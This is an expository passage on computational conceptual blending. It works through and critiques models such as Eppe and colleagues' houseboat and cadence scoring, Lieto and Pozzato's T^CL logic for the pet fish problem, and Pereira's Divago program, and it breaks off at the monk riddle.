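| Plain union | 11 | 11 | 11 | 4 | 37 |
| Houseboat | 10 | 11 | 10 | 9 | 40 |
| Home on both land and water | 11 | 11 | 11 | 9 | 42 |
| Ordinary house | 11 | 11 | 11 | 11 | 44 |
| Boathouse | 11 | 7 | 7 | 5 | 30 |
| Houseboat, with "carries" for "ride" | 10 | 11 | 10 | 7 | 38 |

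### Changing the inputs

The third row of the table is the amphibious vehicle, which is consistent because the printed specifications do not limit a thing to one medium. It merges the same nine pairs as the houseboat but also keeps the house's place on land. Its information value is 22, its compression 20 and its imbalance 0, so it beats the houseboat by two points.

Ruling out the blend takes two axioms, one that an object rests on at most one medium and another that land and water are different. With only the first, a theorem prover would conclude that land and water are the same thing. With both, the blend is inconsistent and its value falls from 42 to 0.

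The second axiom mentions both land and water, so it belongs in the background vocabulary, which has priority 0. Moving land, water, Medium, Object and "on" there takes 15 points from both the plain union and the houseboat, and the houseboat still leads by 25 to 22. The move also excludes the ordinary house in the fourth row, because the program can no longer rename water to land. That "blend" has the highest score these inputs permit, although it contains nothing new.

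The boathouse, by contrast, is a good concept but scores only 30, seven points below the plain union. The published version lacks the passenger and three related elements, and each removal lowers the score. If the passenger were kept, the boathouse would score 11 + 11 + 11 + 5 = 38. Because the formula doesn't distinguish useful parts of a concept from leftovers, removing the unused constant "land" from the houseboat would also lower its score, from 40 to 9 + 11 + 9 + 9 = 38.

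A change of wording can have a similar effect. Suppose the boat specification contains "carries: Boat × Person" instead of "ride: Person × Boat". Because the arguments are in the other order, the houseboat loses two merged pairs (the predicate and its axiom). Its information value remains 21, its compression falls to 14 + 3.5 = 17.5, and its value is 21 + 17.5 − 0.5 = 38. The plain union stays at 37 because it never merged those predicates. The houseboat's lead shrinks from three points to one.

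Priorities can also decide between blends that the logic allows. Once the axioms rule out a home on both land and water, the houseboat and a boat-like home on land both score 40 when every fact has priority 1. The author can make the program keep the boat's position on water, rather than the house's position on land, by raising the priority of that fact to 2. The houseboat then scores 41, while the home on land still scores 40.

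Eppe and colleagues remark that the "precise formalisation is not critical" for this example, but the scores depend on it. However, the printed specifications may be abridged, since they omit the priorities for brevity, and the files the program used may contain the missing axioms.

### Blending two cadences

Eppe and colleagues ran a harder test in music, blending two cadences, which are short chord progressions that mark the end of a phrase. One was the perfect cadence, in this case G7 followed by C, and the other was the Phrygian cadence, B♭ minor followed by C. They report that the blend with the highest value was D♭7 followed by C. Jazz musicians call this a tritone substitution because D♭ is a tritone (six semitones) away from the G it replaces.

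The specifications describe the first chord in two ways, by its actual notes and by the intervals above its root. They contain these priorities:

| First chord | Notes | Intervals above the root |
|---|---|---|
| G7 (perfect) | G 2, B 3, D 1, F 2 | root 3, major third 3, fifth 2, minor seventh 3 |
| B♭ minor (Phrygian) | B♭ 2, D♭ 1, F 2 | root 3, minor third 3, fifth 2 |

The chords have priority 10, and the fact that one follows the other has priority 5. Eppe and colleagues justify the numbers for notes and intervals on musicological grounds. Intervals generally matter more than notes because they determine the type of chord. Notes that stand out in the key receive more weight than other notes. One example is B, which lies a semitone below C and leads up to it.

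Other musical knowledge is in a background theory. One axiom forbids a chord from having both a major and a minor third, so the blend can take its third from only one input. Another relates intervals to notes. The blend takes D♭ from the Phrygian cadence as its root and the major third and minor seventh from G7, and both inputs supply the fifth. The second axiom then determines the notes D♭, F, A♭ and B, of which A♭ is in neither input chord.

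The published priorities do not quite explain this result. D♭ has priority 1, the lowest in its chord, even though the substitution depends on it. The search removes low-priority elements first, so it would remove D♭ before B♭, but the reported blend keeps D♭ and drops B♭. The scores don't fit either, because the perfect cadence scores higher than the tritone substitution. Only the first chords need comparing, since everything after them is the same in both cadences and adds the same amount to every candidate. Using the houseboat arithmetic with priorities in place of counts, the tritone substitution scores 16 + 8 + 8 + 7 = 39. The perfect cadence, which also counts as a blend once the Phrygian input has lost everything that conflicts with it, scores 19 + 7 + 7 + 7 = 40.

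The printed priority of 1 for D♭ is probably a mistake. If it were 3, like B's, the search could keep D♭ and the tritone substitution would score 43. The higher priority would also make musical sense, because D♭ leads down to C by a semitone just as B leads up to it. The discovery therefore depends heavily on an expert's judgement about a single note.

In another experiment, Eppe and colleagues blended chords with cyclic groups, in which repeating one operation eventually leads back to the start. Here the operation adds a fixed interval to a note. An interval of three semitones produces a diminished chord, which jazz musicians and Bach both used to change key. An interval of six produces only two notes, and Eppe and colleagues call it "not particularly interesting". An interval of eleven produces a chord of all twelve notes, which they describe as unplayable and very dissonant. The scoring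 formula would give all three specifications the same value because they differ only in the interval. The researchers used their own knowledge of music to separate the good chords from the bad.

### Whether the principles are needed

Martins and colleagues ask whether a program needs every optimality principle, and whether it needs any, in the title of their 2016 paper, *Optimality Principles in Computational Approaches to Conceptual Blending: Do We Need Them (at) All?*

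Programs differ greatly in how many of the optimality principles they use. *Optimality Principles for Conceptual Blending* describes an early implementation of all eight, while Eppe and colleagues relate their measures to four. In *Characterising cognitively useful blends*, Bourou, Schorlemmer and colleagues (2024) formalise only integration and topology, because both are general and suit their mathematical framework. They acknowledge that the principles are ambiguous and lack experimental support. The choice of principles has therefore rested more on convenience than on evidence about which ones people follow.

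Bourou and colleagues make the conflict between topology and integration precise. They define topology as requiring the blend to contain every element and relation of both inputs. Integration is greatest when every element of the blend is connected through a link between the inputs. In their example, adapted from Fauconnier and Turner, a modern philosopher describes a debate with Kant. The debate is well integrated because it joins two separate bodies of work into one argument, but it does worse on topology because it leaves out Kant's German and his century. By the same definitions, a house next to a boat is perfect on topology and poor on integration. Bourou and colleagues argue that useful blends balance the two, and they support this with worked examples that combine a diagram with the idea of a scale in four different ways. An experiment with human judges would be stronger evidence,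 since the claim is about which blends people find useful.

Li and colleagues raise the more basic objection that the principles can be used to measure the quality of a finished blend but provide no method for building one. A program that relies on them has to generate candidates and test each in turn, which soon becomes impossible. Their example is Divago, a program by Pereira. For each matched pair of elements, Divago can put the first element, the second, a merger of the two, or nothing into the blend. Ten pairs therefore give 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations.

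Divago cannot examine every possible blend, so it uses a genetic algorithm that scores a sample of blends, randomly modifies the best ones, and repeats. Each blend's score is a weighted sum of its scores on the eight principles, with relevance defined as how well the blend serves a given goal. Li and colleagues point out that a high total doesn't guarantee that the blend achieves the goal, because high scores on the other principles can offset a low score on relevance. They prefer to use the goal to choose what enters the blend.

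The objection applies only partly to Eppe and colleagues. Their search uses priorities to avoid building many low-scoring blends, although it cannot yet use the imbalance penalty this way. The drawback is that priorities count twice, first in deciding which blends the program builds and again in ranking them. If an author gives an important element too low a priority, as with the printed value for D♭, later scoring cannot recover the blends that needed that element.

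A program may still need criteria for choosing blends. The houseboat calculation suggests that compression can separate the houseboat from the plain union, which consistency alone cannot do. But none of the three measures can be used to identify an ordinary house as a failed blend, or to show why a boathouse is better without a passenger. Relevance would cover the passenger, but it is one of the principles for which Eppe and colleagues give no numerical measure. A formula for relevance would have to take the blend's purpose into account.

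### Evaluation by argument

A program can let its user set the criteria for choosing blends instead of fixing them in advance. Kaliakatsos-Papakostas, Confalonieri and colleagues (2016) built such a system for musicologists in *An Argument-based Creative Assistant for Harmonic Blending*. The user chooses two harmonic styles, each represented as a set of transitions from one chord to the next, and the program blends pairs of transitions to find ways of moving between the styles. For example, it can look for a path from C major to the remote key of F♯ major.

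The program describes each transition by 17 features. The user chooses which features matter by answering up to nine questions, such as whether semitone steps are important or the chord roots should move by a fifth. Each answer selects a group of features and is treated as an argument, meaning a reason to prefer some blends to others. The program then calculates how strongly each blend resembles each of the two inputs on the selected features. These two values, x and y, are the blend's associations, and their sum is its total association.

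Kaliakatsos-Papakostas and colleagues want to avoid two kinds of bad blend. One is simply a copy of an input. The other keeps what the inputs share but fills in the rest with material from neither. A high total association guards against the second. For the first they use a measure of asymmetry, which should be 0 for a perfectly balanced blend and 1 for a copy:

asym = | (x² + xy)/(x² + y) − (y² + xy)/(y² + x) |

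rate = assoc · (1 − asym) / (assoc + 1 − asym)

The rating is high only if the blend is both strongly associated with the inputs and well balanced, whereas in a plain sum a high score on one could make up for a low score on the other. The asymmetry formula does not work as intended, at least as printed. Associations of 10 and 5 give an asymmetry of 0.71, but the much more lopsided associations of 10 and 1 give only 0.09. A blend that nearly copies one input can therefore be rated almost balanced.

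The second formula also has a weakness, because once a blend shares a moderate number of features with its inputs, the rating depends almost entirely on balance. The balance term is meant to stay between 0 and 1, while the association can be much larger. For a perfectly balanced blend, doubling the association from 15 to 30 raises the rating only from 0.94 to 0.97.

The user can correct for some of this. After each run, the program displays the new transitions in a table, and the musicologist changes the answers if the transitions don't make sense. Kaliakatsos-Papakostas and colleagues designed the system this way because nobody knows beforehand how important each feature is. The only evidence that this helps is informal feedback from music experts. A version that could adjust its own settings remained a plan.

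Answering questions about features is still a limited kind of argument, because the user cannot dispute what a blend means. Confalonieri, Corneli and colleagues, in *Using Argumentation to Evaluate Concept Blends in Combinatorial Creativity*, propose a fuller dialogue and illustrate it with computer icons. A designer has two icons. One shows a magnifying glass over a hard disk and means "search the disk", and the other shows a pen over a document and means "edit the document". Generalising both and combining the results gives a magnifying glass over a document. The designer intends it to mean "preview this page", but it could equally mean "find something in this page".

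No consistency check or sum of priorities can distinguish between those readings, because the picture is the same in both cases. Confalonieri and colleagues therefore treat the intended meaning as a conjecture that others may challenge with counterexamples. They take the designer's options for replying from Imre Lakatos, a philosopher who described how mathematicians revise their claims. The designer can give up the conjecture, restrict it to the cases where it works, or argue that the supposed counterexample doesn't fall under it. If a critic objects that the magnifying glass means "search" in other icons, the designer might reply that the intended meaning applies only to icons of storage devices.

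Unlike a score, the dialogue lets people inspect the reasons for accepting or rejecting a blend, and it can lead to a better one. But Confalonieri and colleagues left the implementation for future work. A program that took part would need to know how other icons use a magnifying glass and what people expect when they see one, which is more background knowledge than a scoring formula needs.

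## Combining typical properties: the pet fish problem

The methods described so far treat every fact about a concept as fixed, such as a house being on land or a boat being on water. But much of what people know about a concept is only typically true. Pets are typically warm and affectionate, yet a tortoise can be a pet. Psychologists call a structured set of typical properties a prototype. The more closely something matches the prototype, the more typical it is, which is why robins are more typical birds than penguins.

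The pet fish problem, also known as the guppy problem, is an example of why prototypes are hard to combine. A guppy is not a typical fish, because people don't eat it, and it is not a typical pet, because people can't stroke it, but it is a very typical pet fish. Its typicality in the combined concept therefore cannot be a simple function of its typicality in the parts.

### Osherson and Smith's argument

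Daniel Osherson and Edward Smith raised the problem in 1981 as an objection to combining prototypes by means of fuzzy set theory, in which things belong to a set to a degree between 0 and 1. The usual fuzzy rule for "and" takes the lower of the two degrees. If c_P(x) is the degree to which x is a pet and c_F(x) the degree to which it is a fish, then

c_P&F(x) = min(c_P(x), c_F(x))

Smith and Osherson (1982), in *Conceptual Combination And Fuzzy Set Theory*, give a guppy the value 0.70 as a pet and 0.30 as a fish. The rule makes it a pet fish to degree 0.30, whereas intuition puts it above both values. (Their own calculation uses 0.80 for "fish", apparently by mistake, but the resulting 0.70 is still too low.)

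They also tested the rule on 48 pictures of objects. One group of 20 people rated the pictures as examples of an adjective such as "brown", a second rated them as examples of a noun such as "apple", and a third as examples of the combination. The rule failed most for adjectives that describe atypical examples of the noun, as "brown" does for apples. Pictures that fitted such combinations averaged 6.93 for the adjective, 3.54 for the noun and 8.52 for the combination on a ten-point scale. The minimum rule predicts at most 3.54 for the combination, averaging the two ratings gives 5.24, and taking the higher one gives 6.93, so all three predictions are too low.

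*Typicality and Compositionality*, by Hampton and Jönsson, describes another of Osherson and Smith's examples, which is evidence against all such formulas. A shape halfway between a circle and a square is as good a circle as it is a square, but it is a much better "round square" than "round circle". A formula that uses only the scores for the parts would have the same two inputs in both cases, so it would have to give the same answer.

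The argument against fuzzy sets assumes that typicality and degree of membership are the same. Hampton and Jönsson point out that the two can differ, since ostriches are less typical than robins but are indisputably birds. If a guppy is fully a pet and fully a fish, the minimum rule correctly makes it fully a pet fish, and its typicality needs a separate explanation. Smith and Osherson themselves later drew this conclusion.

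The argument also depends on the assumption that combining prototypes requires fuzzy logic. Kamp and Partee, in *Prototype theory and compositionality* (1995), replace fuzzy logic with supervaluation theory, which considers all the acceptable ways of making a vague word precise. They argue that this solves most of Osherson and Smith's problems, but not the one about the guppy. Any way of drawing the boundaries that makes something a striped apple also makes it an apple, so it still cannot be a striped apple to a higher degree than it is an apple.

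### Psychological models

James Hampton solves this by combining the properties of the two concepts instead of the scores. People first merge the prototypes of "pet" and "fish" into a new prototype, then compare the guppy with it. The new prototype lacks some properties of pets and some of fish, so a guppy can match it better than it matches either original.

Hampton studied which properties survive combination by asking people to describe categories such as sports, games and "sports that are also games". Other participants then rated how important each property was to each category. A property's importance to the combination was close to a weighted average of its importance to the two parts. Properties that were necessary or impossible for one part generally remained so for the combination. One exception was talking, which people judged impossible for birds but possible for pet birds. When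 two inherited properties conflicted, as warm and cold do for a pet fish, people dropped one of them. For pet birds, they seemed to drop the one whose loss made the rest coherent with the least change.

This account also explains a common departure from logic. People sometimes accept an item as a sport that is also a game even though they reject it as a sport. If they are judging similarity to a merged prototype, a close match to one concept can make up for a poor match to the other. Hampton predicted 90 to 95 percent of the variation in membership ratings for such combinations from the ratings for the two parts. Membership is therefore much more predictable from the parts than the guppy example suggests, although the typical properties of the combination can depend on knowledge beyond the two concepts.

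Edward Wisniewski studied how people combine the two concepts in a noun phrase. In relation linking, they find a relation between the two things, so a "snake mouse" might be a mouse for feeding to snakes. In property mapping, they transfer a property from the modifier to the head noun, so a "snake mouse" might be a mouse with venomous fangs. "Pet fish" fits relation linking better because it means a fish that somebody keeps. That relation implies an owner and a home, which a list of the typical properties of pets and fish may leave out.

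Fintan Costello and Mark Keane instead ask why people prefer one interpretation to another. In their constraint model, a good interpretation is diagnostic, plausible and informative. It is diagnostic if it includes properties that distinguish each of the two concepts from others, which rules out a wild cod as a pet fish. It is plausible if it fits what people already know, which rules out a fish that sleeps on the sofa. It is informative if it conveys more than either concept does alone, which rules out "a fish that lives in water".

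### How T^CL works

Lieto and Pozzato (2018), in *A Description Logic Framework for Commonsense Conceptual Combination*, turned ideas from Hampton's model into a formal procedure. Their logic, T^CL (typicality-based compositional logic), extends a standard description logic with statements about typical members of a concept. Its knowledge base can contain two kinds of general statement:

- C ⊑ D: every C is a D.
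- p :: T(C) ⊑ D: typical Cs are Ds, with degree of belief p.

Description logics use the symbol ⊑ in the opposite direction from the work on amalgams, so the more general concept is on the right. The operator T selects the most normal members of a concept, which allows for exceptions. A knowledge base can state without contradiction that athletes are typically fit, that sumo wrestlers are athletes and that sumo wrestlers are typically not fit. A program can also conclude that bald athletes are typically fit, because nothing connects baldness with fitness.

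Lieto and Pozzato require p to be greater than 0.5 and at most 1, reasoning that a property one believes in less strongly is not typical. They treat the statements as independent and assume that the numbers come from the application, leaving open how to obtain them.

To combine two concepts, someone first has to choose which is the head, the dominant concept, and which is the modifier. In "pet fish" the head is "fish". The procedure then has five steps:

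1. List every scenario, meaning every way of accepting some of the typicality statements about the two concepts and rejecting the rest. With n statements there are 2ⁿ scenarios.
2. Calculate each scenario's probability by multiplying p for every accepted statement and 1 − p for every rejected one.
3. Remove the inconsistent scenarios, which give the combined concept contradictory properties or violate a fixed statement.
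4. Go through the rest in order of decreasing probability, taking equally probable scenarios together as a block. Discard a scenario as trivial if it contains all the typical properties of the head. Also discard it if it includes a property of the modifier that conflicts with a property of the head it has left out.
5. Stop at the first block in which at least one scenario remains. Whatever remains in that block is the result.

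Lieto and Pozzato exclude trivial scenarios because they want combinations to be somewhat surprising. They prove that reasoning in T^CL is EXPTIME-complete, as it is in the description logic that T^CL extends.

### Pet fish with the published probabilities

Their first knowledge base for pet fish has one fixed statement, that fish live only in water, and these seven typical ones:

| Concept | Typical property | Degree of belief |
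|---|---|---|
| Fish | not affectionate | 0.8 |
| Fish | greyish | 0.6 |
| Fish | scaly | 0.9 |
| Fish | not warm | 0.8 |
| Pet | lives out of water | 0.9 |
| Pet | affectionate | 0.8 |
| Pet | warm | 0.8 |

Seven statements give 2⁷ = 128 scenarios. A pet fish cannot live out of water, be both affectionate and not affectionate, or be both warm and not warm, which leaves 36 consistent scenarios. One of the most probable accepts all four statements about fish and rejects all three about pets. Its probability, in the order of the table, is

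0.8 × 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.2 ≈ 0.00138, or 0.138%

Three other scenarios have the same probability because swapping "not affectionate" for "affectionate", "not warm" for "warm", or both leaves the product unchanged. Rejecting "greyish" replaces the factor 0.6 with 0.4, so each scenario in the next block has a probability of 0.092%.

| Properties, besides scaly | With "greyish" (0.138%) | Without "greyish" (0.092%) |
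|---|---|---|
| Not affectionate, not warm | Discarded as trivial | Selected |
| Affectionate, not warm | Discarded for favouring "pet" | Discarded for favouring "pet" |
| Not affectionate, warm | Discarded for favouring "pet" | Discarded for favouring "pet" |
| Affectionate, warm | Discarded for favouring "pet" | Discarded for favouring "pet" |

The resulting pet fish lives in water and is typically scaly, not affectionate and not warm. Its properties no longer include the unwanted greyness, as Lieto and Pozzato intended, but they don't specify another colour, and none of them come from "pet".

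In simple cases like this one, the procedure drops the head's typical property with the lowest degree of belief, then adds any of the modifier's properties that conflict with neither the head nor the fixed statements. Every degree of belief exceeds 0.5, so accepting a statement always makes a scenario more probable, and the selected scenario therefore leaves out as little as it can. It must leave out one typical property of the head to avoid being trivial, and omitting the one with the lowest degree of belief keeps the scenario as probable as possible.

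The pet fish therefore loses its greyness only because "greyish" has the lowest value among the properties of fish. With the same description of fish, a "frozen fish" would lose its greyness too, as long as greyness isn't listed as typical of frozen things. Other examples from the same work follow this pattern. A "stone lion", with "stone" as the head, keeps the lion's tail and loses only the stone's property of rolling, which has the lowest value (0.7). Lieto and Pozzato remark that the only lion-like thing about a stone lion is its shape, but their knowledge base does not include shape.

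### Changing one probability

If the author of the knowledge base raises the confidence that fish are grey from 0.6 to 0.9, the trivial scenario's probability rises to 0.207%, and the logic discards it as before. Rejecting "greyish" reduces the probability to 0.023%, but rejecting either "not affectionate" or "not warm" reduces it only to 0.052%. The procedure reaches these last two scenarios first and stops there.

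| Degree of belief that fish are greyish | Selected descriptions of a pet fish |
|---|---|
| 0.6 | Scaly, not affectionate, not warm |
| 0.8 | The description above, and both of those below, as a three-way tie |
| 0.9 | Greyish, scaly, not warm; or greyish, scaly, not affectionate |

With the higher value, the pet fish is grey in both results. Each result also omits either affection or warmth, the two properties that most clearly separate pet fish from other pets.

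Lieto and Pozzato tried a second set of numbers, with 0.8 for both "greyish" and "scaly" and 0.9 for the other two properties of fish. The logic then selects two descriptions, one that includes "scaly" but no colour and one that includes "greyish" but not "scaly". They consider this acceptable because the right answer is among the results and a person can choose it.

They also state that the method fails only if the property that ought to disappear has the highest degree of belief, but their algorithm fails in more cases than that. In the first knowledge base, with a value of 0.85 for "greyish", below the 0.9 for "scaly", the pet fish stays grey. For the method to work, the unwanted property must have the lowest value among the head's typical properties, or tie for the lowest. Someone who assigns the values with the answer in mind can easily arrange this, but values estimated from data about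 fish in general might not meet the condition, since a property can be very common among fish and still be rare among pet fish.

The choice of head matters just as much. If "pet" is the head and the first set of numbers stays the same, no consistent scenario can contain all the typical properties of pets, because pets typically live out of water and fish never do. No scenario then counts as trivial, and the first block already produces a warm, affectionate, scaly, greyish animal that lives in water. Lieto and Pozzato assume that somebody has identified the head correctly. The last noun is usually the head, but they say there is no clear rule, and they depart from the usual order for "stone lion". For "anti-hero", which combines "hero" and "villain", they choose "villain" as the head because they think an anti-hero shares more typical traits with villains.

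### Properties that neither part supplies

Many pet fish live in bowls, and Lieto and Pozzato consider a pet fish to be typically red. Neither property appears in their descriptions of pets and fish, so selecting properties from those descriptions cannot produce either one. The same is true of Hampton's example of pet birds, which people say live in cages although neither pets nor birds typically do.

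Lieto and Pozzato reply that one can add the statement "typical pet fish are red" without causing a contradiction, and they count this as handling emergent properties. It does show that the logic allows such properties, which a stricter system might not. But whoever adds the statement must already know that pet fish are typically red. The logic can store that fact and reason with it, but cannot derive it by combining "pet" with "fish".

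Hampton and Jönsson accept the need for outside knowledge. The strict principle of compositionality holds that the content of a complex concept depends only on the contents of its parts and how they are combined. They concede that prototypes usually fail this strict version, and they add "together with general knowledge" to the principle. They also recognise that a theory that can draw on any general knowledge may no longer predict anything. They think prototype theory avoids this problem because it still makes testable predictions, such as which properties people will think a modified concept keeps. In one of their studies, the more strongly people associated a property with a plain noun, the more strongly they tended to associate it with the modified noun.

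General knowledge can add properties to a combination in two ways. People may remember birds in cages from pet shops and friends' homes. A program that works this way needs a record of each combination in advance, so it cannot add properties to a combination nobody has encountered. Hampton and Jönsson also suggest that people could infer the cage from the idea that an uncaged bird would not remain a pet for long. The same reasoning suggests a bowl for a pet fish, since an animal that lives in water needs a container of water to live in somebody's home. This knowledge still comes from outside the two concepts, but it is general enough to apply to a pet newt or a pet octopus. T^CL as described has no step that introduces new properties this way. Adding one would require rules or frames like those some blending systems use.

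### Later applications and evaluations

In the same work, Lieto and Pozzato apply T^CL to a common reasoning error. When people read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate concerned with social justice, most judge it more probable that she is a feminist bank teller than that she is a bank teller. This is impossible, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. T^CL scores how well each category fits Linda's description, giving "feminist bank teller" 1.56 and "bank teller" 0. This ranking matches most people's choice, but "bank teller" scores 0 because the knowledge base attributes none of Linda's traits to bank tellers.

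Later systems use the logic mostly to create categories for organising content. DEGARI, described in *A Commonsense Reasoning Framework for Explanatory Emotion Attribution, Generation and Re-classification* (2021), combines emotions into compound ones and uses these to reclassify items. *A sensemaking system for grouping and suggesting stories from multiple affective viewpoints* (2023) applies T^CL to stories in museums and lists earlier uses in recommending music, art and multimedia. These tasks tolerate more error than the pet fish problem, because a combined category can help somebody find a story even if the category lacks some properties people would expect.

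The most recent system is MET^CL (2025), which generates metaphors. It treats the subject of the metaphor as the head and the concept that describes it as the modifier. In "my lawyer is a shark", the lawyer would receive the typical properties of sharks that are compatible with being a lawyer. *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (Donvito and Lieto, 2026) reports that human judges gave positive ratings to the properties MET^CL generated.

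Donvito and Lieto also compared MET^CL with other systems by how closely their mechanisms match psychological theories. Four of the six criteria, with a combined weight of 0.6 out of 1, come from the theory that people understand analogies by mapping structure. The other two, with a combined weight of 0.4, come from the theory that a metaphor places its subject in a category. The Structure-Mapping Engine, a long-established analogy program, scored 0.6, MET^CL scored 0.4 and language models scored 0.1.

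The weights largely explain the order of the first two, since each program implements one of the theories and scores nothing on the other. The text of the comparison says that MET^CL also meets a third criterion, the ability to project new inferences, but the table of scores doesn't count this. Counting it would raise the score to 0.5 without changing the order. The language models ranged from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o and are now well out of date. They received no credit for forming categories, although Donvito and Lieto call it an open question whether they do. Lieto co-developed both T^CL and MET^CL, so an independent comparison would be more convincing. It would also need to examine the combinations themselves, because a program can follow a theory of metaphor closely and still produce a grey pet fish if its knowledge base has the wrong numbers.

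## Where new structure in a blend comes from

Pereira (2004), in *Um Modelo Computacional de Criatividade*, gives the blending program Divago this rule: if something lives in a house and its habitat is water, then it lives in a water tank in the house. Applied to a pet fish that lives in a house, the rule adds a tank that neither input contains. The tank is therefore emergent structure, although the rule already specified it.

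Fauconnier and Turner's three sources of emergent structure (composition, completion and elaboration) have counterparts in programs. The counterpart of composition is recombination, which puts facts from both inputs into one description. To complete a blend, a program finds a stored pattern that the blend partly matches and adds the missing parts. To elaborate it, the program derives further facts by applying rules or simulating what would happen.

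### Adding a fact to the houseboat

Amalgams and colimits recombine facts, and any other new structure has to come from background axioms, as the note A♭ did in the blend of two cadences. The houseboat blend has no such axioms, so its only new structure is the pairing of a resident with a place on water.

A person can see at once that such a home might drift away with its owner asleep inside. A program cannot conclude this, because neither specification contains anything about drifting. Somebody has to store a further statement, such as

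on(x, water) → canDrift(x)

It then follows that the houseboat can drift. But the same rule applies to the original boat, so drifting is really an inherited property that the boat's description had left out. A conclusion that holds only for the blend needs a rule with conditions from both inputs, for instance that a home that can drift needs a permanent mooring:

liveIn(p, x) and canDrift(x) → needsMooring(x)

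Only the houseboat meets both conditions. It gets its resident from the house, which cannot drift, and its ability to drift from the boat, which has no resident. Pereira's rule about the tank works the same way, since pets live in houses and fish live in water.

### How Divago works

Divago, whose name is Portuguese for "I wander", blends two concepts that a user picks or the program draws at random. Its knowledge base contains five kinds of structure:

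- Concept maps are semantic networks made of two-place relations, such as ability(horse, run) and pw(leg, horse), where "pw" means "is part of".
- Rules add or delete relations when certain conditions hold.
- Integrity constraints list combinations that should not occur, such as being both dead and alive. Violating one lowers a blend's score but does not exclude the blend.
- Instances are concrete examples, such as a drawing of a particular house.
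- Frames are sets of conditions that a concept map may satisfy.

Some frames describe familiar things. For example, if something has a container and a part that moves it, and somebody drives it, then it is a means of transport and carries people. Other frames are instructions for building a blend, such as keeping all the relations of the first input. The "new ability" frame requires that something gain an ability from the other input and also have a part that provides it, so a horse that can fly must have something like wings. Pereira notes that most of the knowledge Divago needs, including the majority of the frames, is in a shared "generic domain" rather than in the descriptions of individual concepts.

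To match two concept maps, Divago looks for the same pattern of identically named relations in both. For a horse and a bird, it finds three mappings, with 6, 5 and 21 pairs. The largest sensibly pairs the horse with the bird, but it also pairs the number 4 with the number 2, because a horse has four hooves and a bird has two wings. If the blend puts the horse in the bird's place, ability(bird, fly) becomes ability(horse, fly). A genetic algorithm then searches the possible combinations of such choices.

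Before scoring a candidate, Divago can elaborate it. It applies any rules whose conditions hold, adds the consequences of any frames that the candidate satisfies, and completes frames that the candidate nearly satisfies. For a frame f and a blend b, the evidence for completion is

e(f, b) = (conditions satisfied / all conditions) · (1 − ι)ᵛ

where v is the number of integrity constraints violated and ι is a penalty between 0 and 1. If the evidence exceeds a threshold that the user sets, Divago adds the missing relations. In one of Pereira's examples, a horse-bird meets two of a frame's three conditions and lacks only the ability to fly. The evidence is 2/3, so with a threshold of 0.6 the creature gains that ability.

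Pereira concedes that this kind of completion can be unsafe, since nothing apart from the evidence score checks whether the added fact is correct or meaningful. For example, a frame that requires wings, feathers and flight would give a penguin the ability to fly.

Elaboration happens during the search, so the search can select a poor combination if the rules repair it. Pereira made this step optional because it can hide flaws in the blending itself. The experiments with houses and boats, horses and birds, and pairs of nouns all ran without it, so they tested recombination alone.

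### Recombination in three experiments

In the first experiment, Divago combined a house with a sailing boat, using only the mapping and blending steps. Each input had a concept map and a simple line drawing. One mapping paired the door with the sail, the window with the hatch, the roof with the mast, and the body of the house with the vessel. Divago produced more than 1,300 drawings, including repeats, from four mappings. Over 90% clearly differed from typical drawings of houses or boats, often because parts were missing or overlapped. Pereira describes the results as novel but potentially pointless.

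The relations available for these blends included live_in(human, sailing boat), the central idea of a houseboat. The blends could not include anything about drifting or mooring because neither concept map did.

The target in the second experiment was a winged horse like Pegasus, which Pereira defined as the horse's concept map with added relations for wings and flight. Divago ran 30 times with each setting. Novelty measured a blend's distance from the nearer input, and usefulness measured its closeness to the target. The results below come from a setting that gave 80% of the weight to satisfying the user's query and 20% to integration.

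| What the query asked for | Median novelty | Median usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| The relations about flying | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| The horse's relational structure | 0.00 | 0.74 |
| The horse's elements and the relations about flying | 0.35 | 0.81 |
| The horse's structure and elements, and the relations about flying | 0.16 | 0.76 |

A query for flight alone produced a jumble with little resemblance to a horse. A query for the horse's structure alone produced an ordinary horse, which already scored 0.74 for usefulness. Improving on that score required a query for both, which nearly amounts to describing a winged horse. Pereira acknowledges steering the results through the choice of concepts and frames. The program mostly contributed extras, such as the feathers, beak or chirping that some of the winged horses had.

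For the third experiment, Pereira used 179 noun descriptions that Fintan Costello had written for C3, a program based on the constraint model of concept combination. Pereira first wrote interpretations for 30 pairs of nouns and adjusted the frames until Divago's output came close to them. Divago then combined 33 new pairs and achieved an average usefulness of 78%.

Usefulness had a different meaning here. A combination scored 100% if it had properties such as a colour, a shape, a material and a function, and violated no constraints. This standard was low enough that a "train building" that transports people scored 100%, as did a "herring instrument" that no longer played music. Pereira and Cardoso (2006) explain in *Experiments with free concept generation in Divago* that the experiment left out completion and elaboration, so Divago could not use background rules to infer that a building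 is a poor vehicle.

A comparison with C3 shows a limit of recombination. Pereira tried to reproduce C3's interpretations of 20 phrases with Divago, and the median error was one relation. But two interpretations were off by eight and ten relations, because C3 had used knowledge about a third noun, which Divago couldn't bring in by selecting from the other two.

### Rules for creatures and a monk

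Elaboration played a part in the fourth experiment, which used fantasy creatures. Another researcher, who did not know how Divago worked, invented 42 combinations by pairing creatures from a set of 12 based on the card game Magic: The Gathering. Divago could reproduce only five exactly, even when the query listed every relation in the target. One reason was that each element of an input can become only one thing in the blend. If a creature has a strength of 1 and a defence of 1, Divago cannot change one to 2 and leave the other alone.

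Another obstacle was a one-legged creature that moved by jumping, although neither input contained jumping. The researcher had reasoned that a creature with one leg has no other way to move. Pereira turned this reasoning into a rule that gives a creature with an odd number of legs a wooden leg in the empty place and makes it move by jumping.

Pereira then replaced the creatures with a horse, a dragon and a werewolf, kept the frames, and added only a few rules and constraints. Nearly every blend satisfied the query, which required one creature's structure and at least two body parts from the other. The less successful blends included a creature with a missing wing and one with four back legs. The frames therefore worked for creatures they were not designed for, although the constraints did not prevent every malformed body.

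Fauconnier and Turner discuss a riddle in which a monk walks up a mountain one day and back down the same path on a later day. Is there a place on the path that he passes at the same time on both days? If one imagines both walks on a single day, two monks are walking towards each other and must meet, although neither walk alone contains a meeting.

To reproduce this, Divago uses a frame that puts both walks on the same day and a rule about motion. For two travellers who start at the same time from positions p₁ and p₂, with velocities v₁ and v₂, the time until they meet is

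t = (p₁ − p₂) / (v₂ − v₁)

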